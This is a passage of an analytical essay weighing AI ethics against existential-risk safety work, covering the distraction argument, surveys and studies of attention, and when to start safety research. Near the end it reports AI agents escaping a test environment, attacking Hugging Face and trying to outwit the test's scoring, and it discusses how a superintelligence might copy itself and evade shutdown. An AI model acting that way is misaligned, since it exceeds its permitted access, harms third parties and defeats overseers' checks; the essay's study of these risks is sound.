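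Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Several researchers might each act sensibly, without knowing of one another, and make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could count their failure to coordinate as a human failing, but then all technological disasters come from human failings by definition, and advice to reduce human failings gives an engineer or a legislator nothing to do.

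People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. That is a reason to doubt that people would recognise the relevant failing in time. Some critics add that there will be later chances to intervene, but this supports waiting more than it supports putting present harms first.

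The argument does show that careful testing, honest reporting and competent regulation are worth having even if AI never becomes much more capable. An AI ethicist and a safety researcher could both support them without agreeing about superintelligence.

### The distraction argument

Gebru lost her job at Google over a 2021 paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. In 2023 she called warnings about extinction a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies. That year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote an article in *Scientific American* whose headline dismissed the warnings as "end-of-humanity hype". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Kate Crawford had made much the same argument in 2016, but by 2023 the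 heads of AI companies were issuing the warnings themselves, which gave the critics a new reason to be suspicious.

The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought the doomsday story encouraged nations to race to develop AI, which helped technology companies attract investment and weakened calls for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excluded other people. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

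Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives the most detailed recent version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He writes that American tobacco executives met in a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies found a better strategy in drawing attention to enormous future risks, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the companies themselves can control what they have built. He points out that executives and researchers published their open letters of 2023 while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law with rules on present harms. In September of that year, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had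 designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This evidence is a sequence of events, and it would look much the same if the Commission had weakened the law for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the story and kept telling it. Telling politicians that your product may end civilisation is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Commercial motives can't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Hinton left Google largely so that he could criticise the company freely.

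The 2024 paper *AI and the falling sky* also objects that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they guide public debate about ethics. The objection is fair, but the obvious remedy is to listen to more people who don't own shares in AI companies, including about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction argument into premises as well. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's institute, so they aren't all neutral, but their reconstruction is close to what the critics say:

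1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

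The causal claims in the first premise are hard to establish. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and much of the alarm. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

But the second premise is the weakest, because all four effects could occur without present harms losing any attention. Häggström illustrates this with a simple model in which newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI's effects on society, 20 about safety and 80 about ethics. If the total is fixed and safety rises to 40, ethics falls to 60. But if alarm about extinction makes editors more interested in the whole subject and the total rises to 150, there is room for 110 on ethics even with 40 on safety. Which of these happens is an empirical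 question, and the answer could differ for newspapers, foundations and parliaments.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the danger is, which the argument doesn't address. If talk of extinction does take attention away from present harms, that is a pure loss if the danger is imaginary, as Whittaker believes. If the danger is real, some of the loss may be worth accepting, just as a hospital may postpone routine operations during an epidemic. Häggström thinks AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the case for existential risk. This is too sweeping if it includes everyone who doubts that case, but it fits those who rely on the charge of distraction alone.

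### What the tests of crowding out found

The open letters of spring 2023 made it possible to compare attention before and after them. In March, more than 30,000 people signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, and in May several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked at what happened to AI ethics over the rest of the year. Häggström relies on his comparison, as do Swoboda and colleagues.

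Grunewald found that Google searches for well-known AI ethicists and their organisations mostly stayed level or rose. Funding continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Grunewald also estimated that when searches about existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero.

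Grunewald admits that each piece of evidence is weak on its own. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the letters and made people curious about everything to do with AI, so AI ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may have been almost final by the spring. The comparison is good evidence against the sudden collapse in support for AI ethics that some of that summer's complaints might have suggested, but it can't rule out a smaller or slower loss.

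An experiment avoids the problem of ChatGPT because the researcher decides which danger each person hears about. Friedrich ran one in 2023 as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. He surveyed 82 people, mostly or entirely students, and varied whether they thought about AI safety or AI bias first. Those who began with safety were more supportive of policies against bias (a coefficient of 0.23), and none of the measures of concern about bias fell. People who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other (a modest correlation of 0.28). With so few participants, one positive result could easily be due to chance.

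Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did something similar on a much larger scale, running three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing at all. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

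| Rating | Study | Effect of reading about existential risk | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
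| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected here for the number of tests. Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the larger third study, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. A simple average of the two differences is a fall of about 0.15 points. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but if such headlines distract people at all, they don't distract them much.

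A survey of attitudes doesn't show how institutions divide their budgets, since a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both extinction risk and present harms. The participants also read five short items on one occasion, whereas a minister may hear about extinction from advisers for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

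News coverage is closer to a limited resource, since editors have only so many pages. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of reporting in many countries, existential risk was the fifth most common of six categories, behind social, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists concentrate on tangible social harms more than AI researchers do. So newspapers haven't abandoned present harms for stories about extinction. But the studies count articles, and one front-page interview with a famous scientist might influence a government more than fifty reports on local cases of fraud.

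Anyone who pays for an advertisement has to choose which risks to mention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence have their own reasons to give present harms more space.

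Research papers provide the newest and longest-running data. Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the two fields weren't competing for a fixed number of places.

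The one sign that present harms have lost attention comes from the general conferences on machine learning and language processing, which most AI researchers attend. The share of ethics papers there fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 per cent. AI ethics might also have grown faster if safety had stayed small, since a student who wrote about attacks on chatbots could have written about biased chatbots instead, but a count of papers can't show whether that would have happened.

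Most of the new safety research also has little direct connection to superintelligence. Almost three quarters of it consists of interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling AI systems that might resist, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. If safety research is crowding out ethics research at these conferences, the cause is mostly work on today's language models, much of which would probably exist without Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence.

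The same figures support a different complaint, that safety researchers ignore certain people. About 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro assigned most work on social bias to ethics, so they also looked at the papers' wording, regardless of category. Out of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. This is good evidence of a division of labour, and if only safety research shapes companies' frameworks, some harms may well have no one working to prevent them. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, so the figures aren't evidence that work on racial harm shrank.

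The evidence about legislative time is the thinnest. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, by contrast, focused mostly on extreme risks. They think this was reasonable for an international meeting, much as a climate summit focuses more on global warming than on local air pollution. These are all examples, and someone arguing the opposite could choose others. A proper test would compare the hours committees and their staff spent on each subject before and after 2023, preferably in several countries.

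### Common ground, and where it runs out

If attention to one problem doesn't reduce attention to the other, people may not have to choose between them. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that three measures would help with both. First, AI researchers could come to see benefit to society as the aim of their work. Second, they could do more technical research on safety, such as how to prevent harmful side effects. This research could apply both to a military drone that kills civilians and to a superintelligence that attacks people in the course of trading shares, because each causes harm while pursuing another goal. Third, governments could learn enough about AI to regulate it sensibly, which was difficult when companies paid experts much more than the state did.

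Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked what the two kinds of work might compete for. She conceded that most media articles on advanced AI were alarmist, and she would have been happy if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence and covered current systems instead. She saw little competition for money, because donors such as Elon Musk gave to safety research out of a particular interest in advanced AI and would probably not have funded work on current problems instead. She also saw little competition for talent, because the safety field was too small to take many people from other fields and the two problems tended to attract different people.

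Her point about donors still holds for those who care only about advanced AI, but not for a government research council or general foundation willing to fund either kind of work. Her point about talent, like Bostrom's argument, relied on the field being tiny. The field now publishes more conference papers than AI ethics, so its effect on the supply of researchers can no longer be assumed to be negligible.

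Others have looked for agreement on policy. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed that there is no sharp boundary between near-term and long-term concerns. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. One legislator might vote for compulsory audits because she worries about biased hiring software, and another because he worries about AI that deceives its makers. They can pass the law without deciding which danger is greater. The agreement would be harder to maintain once they had to write the auditors' instructions, because the auditors can't look for everything.

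The two groups of researchers do not work together much. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The fields overlap more in their subjects than in their people. For instance, ethicists want automated decisions to be transparent to those they affect, while safety researchers want to understand what happens inside a model. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the groups may be less separate than they appear from the 83 per cent figure.

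They also describe a complaint in the other direction, from some engineers who find AI ethics hard to act on because a demand for justice doesn't specify what to change in a model. These engineers question how useful the work is, but they seldom ask ethicists to stop.

Häggström noticed the same asymmetry. He had expected each side to accuse the other of using up all the attention, but calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He found few examples in the opposite direction beyond an occasional snide remark. He hadn't made a systematic count, and he acknowledges that his loyalties lie mostly with safety research. The asymmetry could also have an innocent explanation, since people who think they are losing money and attention have more reason to complain than those who are gaining them. Tegmark didn't ask anyone to stop working on surveillance, but an ethicist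 could reasonably take his remark about extinction to suggest that the work hardly mattered.

Häggström would like the two sides to unite against people who want to develop AI as fast as possible with few rules. As one step, he recommends that safety researchers talk less about future generations and more about the danger to people alive today. He also points out that many experts now expect the critical developments within years, so calling them "long-term" is misleading. Both suggestions would remove some needless disagreement, but they would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is fictional.

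Even people who agree that both dangers are real must sometimes choose which to address. Cleaning a model's training data may reduce bias and offensive language but do little to prevent a very capable system from pursuing the wrong goal. Limiting the most powerful systems to a few companies might make a reckless race less likely, but it would also give those companies more of the power that ethicists already think they abuse.

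The mathematician can still take only one job. Even if she worked on interpretability, where methods for seeing inside a model could reveal both bias and hidden plans, she would have to choose which systems to study first. The bias laboratory would want her to begin with the hiring software that is rejecting people this month, while the safety researchers would probably start her on the most capable model they could get access to. A foundation with one grant left would face the same decision, even if both applications were excellent.

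## The case for waiting, and how an important problem becomes urgent

People who favor waiting can agree with Bostrom that superintelligence might destroy humanity, but they disagree with him about when to start working to prevent that. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a researcher who begins in the 2060s will know roughly what kind of machine it is. She will have better tools, and a richer world will probably pay for more colleagues. A researcher who begins today has none of these advantages, and she could be helping a malaria charity instead.

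### Why later work might be better

Andrew Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant was fair in the mid-2010s, when nobody could say whether the first superintelligence would be a learning program, a simulated brain or something no one had thought of. Yann LeCun argued similarly in 2024 that it would have been hard to make turbojets safe before anyone had invented them. An engineer in 1925 could have worried about aircraft that carried hundreds of people across an ocean, but he had no turbojet to test to failure.

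Superintelligence also seemed far enough away to allow for patience. The Oxford colleague who left it off his list of the ten worst threats told Thornhill that it was "a second half of the 21st century problem". That was later than most experts expected, but not wildly so. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Oren Etzioni had also relied on a survey to argue that few experts expected superhuman AI soon.

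Researchers who start on a problem early risk wasting their work. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wanted early AI safety researchers to succeed, described this risk in a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved it anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Her choices were reasonable, but nobody could see the problem clearly so far in advance, which Ord calls nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

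If he was right, Bostrom's half a dozen researchers could have been far too few for the size of the problem and still have been working on it too early. We therefore can't tell from the number of researchers whether it is time to add more.

Anyone who waits needs a way to know when to stop waiting. In 2020, Etzioni suggested that people treat certain achievements in AI as canaries in a coal mine, and start to worry when one occurs. But it is unclear how much time such a warning would leave. Thornhill notes that when *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the prediction was that a program would need another decade to beat the best human player at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016.

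Thornhill also repeats a story that the computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. The story shows how badly an expert can misjudge what is possible. But the first atomic bomb came twelve years after Szilard's idea, so even a sudden discovery can leave some time to prepare, though whether it leaves enough depends on how long the preparation takes.

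### Later chances to step in

Some people are relaxed about timing because they expect humanity to have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one".

The Noema essay by Blake Richards and his co-authors describes more checkpoints. A superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until someone had automated the whole economy. It could use weapons of mass destruction only if it had access to them. People could refuse at any of these stages. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested a last checkpoint in 2016 when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was calling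 AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and they expect little from the later ones. A machine much better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone switched it off. This argument follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, so it is hard to dispute, but it applies only to machines that meet the definition. Real systems may spend years being dangerous in some ways and clumsy in others, and people might catch one during that time.

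The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. People can use it only if they recognise what they are about to build and agree not to build it. Developers often fail to predict which abilities a new model will have, and methods for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter called for, and they doubt that companies will hold back later, when there is more money to lose.

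Even if the checkpoints are real, they are a weak reason to put off all work on the problem. Before a company decides whether to launch a system, someone must work out which test results should stop the launch and how to check that a competitor has stopped too. Anyone counting on the checkpoints should therefore want early work on tests and agreements, even if they would leave the rest until later.

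### Which work should come early

Ord thought some kinds of work are less valuable when done early and others are more valuable, so he did not take nearsightedness as a reason for everyone to wait. He described four reasons for starting early.

Three kinds of work are more valuable when done early. The first is course setting. If a movement is training specialists for one particular risk when it should be training generalists, every year of delay adds more people with the wrong training. The second is self-improvement, such as taking a degree, because someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it. The third is growth. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but recruiting people can increase the supply of labour much more, since some of them will recruit others. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred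 hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

The last reason is serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, just as builders need one storey of a skyscraper in place before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he could not say how early research on existential risk would need to begin.

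In 2014 he advised spending the next decade mostly on the first three and leaving more of the direct research until later. Expert surveys at the time put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, which was plenty of time for a small movement to grow. He did allow for a little early research, which might show whether the risk was credible, earn the subject some academic respect, and give recruits something to do, since a movement is hard to sustain if everything about it stays abstract.

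Ord was therefore close to Ng on much of the technical research, but on recruitment he was close to Bostrom, who wanted able people in place early. But the exceptions may cover more than he intended. Students learn research by doing it, so it is hard to see how anyone could train a hundred AI safety researchers without a good deal of AI safety research going on.

The advice also depends on how close superintelligence is. As it gets closer, a new recruit has less time to recruit others, and researchers can see more clearly what they have to deal with, so the reasoning that favoured building the field in 2014 will at some point favour direct work.

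### A problem that needs ten years

Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes ten years of research that has to be done in sequence. Researchers need a theory of what to measure before they can build the instruments, and they need the instruments before they can run trials, so more money won't shorten the ten years.

Suppose also that nearsightedness fades with time. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, researchers who begin now have a 50 per cent chance of working on the right problem, rising to 60 per cent if they begin in 5 years and 90 per cent if they begin in 30. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but a planner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is 5 years away, a 40 per cent chance that it is 15 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 40.

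| Superintelligence arrives in | Chance of a solution in time if research begins now | If it begins in 5 years | If it begins in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (20% likely) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years (40% likely) | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 40 years (40% likely) | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Overall | 40% | 48% | 36% |

The planner does best by waiting five years, because the research still finishes in time for the 15-year date and the researchers begin with a clearer view. Starting at once is worse than that, and waiting thirty years is the worst choice. This is about the strongest case for waiting, and it doesn't depend on dismissing the risk.

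The advantage of waiting in this example is also fragile, because the delayed research finishes in the same year that the machine arrives. If the middle date turns out to be 14 years instead of 15, the overall chance for those who waited five years drops from 48 per cent to 24 per cent, while the chance for those who began at once stays at 40 per cent. Someone who can't predict the date to within a year should leave a margin. The example also assumes that researchers who begin now can't learn from their mistakes. In practice they would probably discover some of them and change direction, which would make an early start better than it looks in the table.

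If the research takes ten years, someone who plans to wait for a warning sign needs one that comes ten years ahead. If many teams could split the work and finish it in a year, a much later warning would do, as long as enough trained people were available. The two sides should therefore make it one of their main questions how much of the research has to be done in sequence, and neither has much evidence on this. AI systems that do research could also shorten the ten years.

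If the superintelligent machine is five years away, research begun on any of the three starting dates will be unfinished when it arrives, and will help only if partial results are useful. Besides starting earlier, the only way to gain time is to delay the machine.

### What AI researchers say about working on it now

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Each round had between 352 respondents (the first) and 2,778 (the third), according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

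The 2016 survey included a short argument by Russell that a highly capable machine might do great harm while pursuing a badly specified goal. Most respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but a majority thought that working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. So many of the people best placed to do the work favored waiting, even though they took the problem fairly seriously.

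In the same survey, just under half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By 2022 the share had risen to a little over two thirds. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that it was 72 per cent in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Most of the increase therefore came before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

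The question was whether safety research should get more than it gets now. Because the field had grown, people who wanted an increase in 2024 were asking for more than people who wanted one in 2016. But respondents weren't asked what should get less, so a researcher could support more money for safety without giving anything up, and still think his own work on speech recognition was a better use of his time.

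The 2024 answers on other subjects suggest that support for safety research is broad but not especially strong. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

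The median probability that respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

### How far away superintelligence is

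In the same surveys, the expected dates have moved earlier, mostly since 2022. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 respondents gave this even odds by 2061, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the date at 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports 2047 for the 2023 survey, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. In the 2024 survey, the even-odds date was 2042.

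However, when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field. The surveys are therefore more reliable as evidence that researchers have shortened their timelines than as a guide to when anything will happen.

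Ord returned to the subject of timing in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay that collects forecasts from people who disagree, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*; and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Two other sets of forecasts come from larger groups. One is from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. The other is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026 of a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction.

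| Who | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | even odds by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | a "first general AI system" that passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 |
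| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of technological progress | even odds by 2038 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | even odds by 2042 |
| Erdil, as Ord reports | full automation of remote work | even odds by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts), if it comes before 2100 |

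None of the definitions exactly matches Bostrom's, and some of the disagreement about dates comes from differences in what is being counted. The median date of 2050 in the last row also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, lower than the 50 per cent the date alone suggests.

A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but he gives a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is more than about 25 years away. Ord himself gives a 10 per cent chance that it is less than 3 years away and a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 100 years away.

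Even so, timelines have shortened a great deal. Ord quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observes that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years. People with long timelines then saw no sign that human-level AI would come within thirty years and thought it premature to work on controlling it. Many of those who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, a forecast that would have sounded alarmist in 2014.

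A problem can also become urgent as time passes, even if the forecasts don't change. In 2014, the experts' range of 2040 to 2050 was 26 to 36 years away, and it is now 14 to 24 years away. If the research takes ten years, someone who accepted those dates in 2014 and reasonably decided to wait would now have as little as four years left before they had to start. Forecasts have since moved earlier, which leaves even less time.

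Recent measurements give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. But software tasks are tidier than most jobs, and a model that can finish a day's programming may still be unable to run a project for a year.

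The slower forecasts still support waiting, at least for some kinds of work. Ord points out that nine years ago large language models did not exist. If transformative AI comes in 2035 or later, the leading companies, the technology and the governments in charge may all be different. Research that depends on the details of a 2026 model could then be as badly aimed as anything he warned about in 2014. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 52 per cent thought that human-level AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and it isn't clear how the pollsters chose it. But if the majority is right, human-level AI depends on something nobody has invented yet, like the turbojet in LeCun's comparison.

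Ord himself doesn't think that uncertainty justifies waiting. He gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. An eruption is unlikely, but she can't carry on as if it won't happen. He also expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events happen, when only crude responses will be possible. He would put somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone suggests, because people are least prepared for them. He would not give up projects that take years to produce results. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

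In a conversation with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at early dates has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. A foundation can follow this advice, but the mathematician has only one career. If she started a five-year doctorate this autumn, she would finish a year after Kokotajlo's median date and seven years before Ord's. She would have to consider which jobs other people were leaving undone, as well as which forecast she believed.

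### The July incident and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

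These machines were not superintelligent. OpenAI had given them a hacking task, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights. The investigators' explanation doesn't involve a wish to survive or gain power, and people regained control. The incident therefore provides little evidence about when a machine might exceed human ability in virtually every field, or whether anyone could stop it.

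The agents' behavior bears on some of the arguments for waiting. In Bostrom's paperclip example, a system does harm because the harm serves an unrelated goal, and the agents did something like this on a small scale in pursuit of a test score. Researchers once had only thought experiments, but now they can study logs. Someone who expects superintelligence to work on quite different principles can reply that the logs are mostly about today's designs, and may be right. But Ng's objection that there was nothing to work on productively is much weaker than it was.

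Schmidt's question about whether humans would notice also has a partial answer. Humans did notice this attack, but OpenAI was slow to trace it to its own agents. By the company's account, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and it worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public. A week's delay was tolerable with these agents, but it might not be with a system that was trying to stay hidden.

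Warnings from inside the industry followed. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying his employer and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

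On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. In 2023 no leading company had joined the proposed pause. This change suggests that Swoboda and colleagues may have been a little too pessimistic about what companies will say after they have seen something go wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the call was too weak. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

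President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. The public is more sympathetic. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The warnings are evidence of what some well-informed people believe, including some who have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they don't measure the risk. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories, several of whom spoke of human extinction, and it admits that the sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, and those who worked on safety were more likely to take part. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind,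 told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

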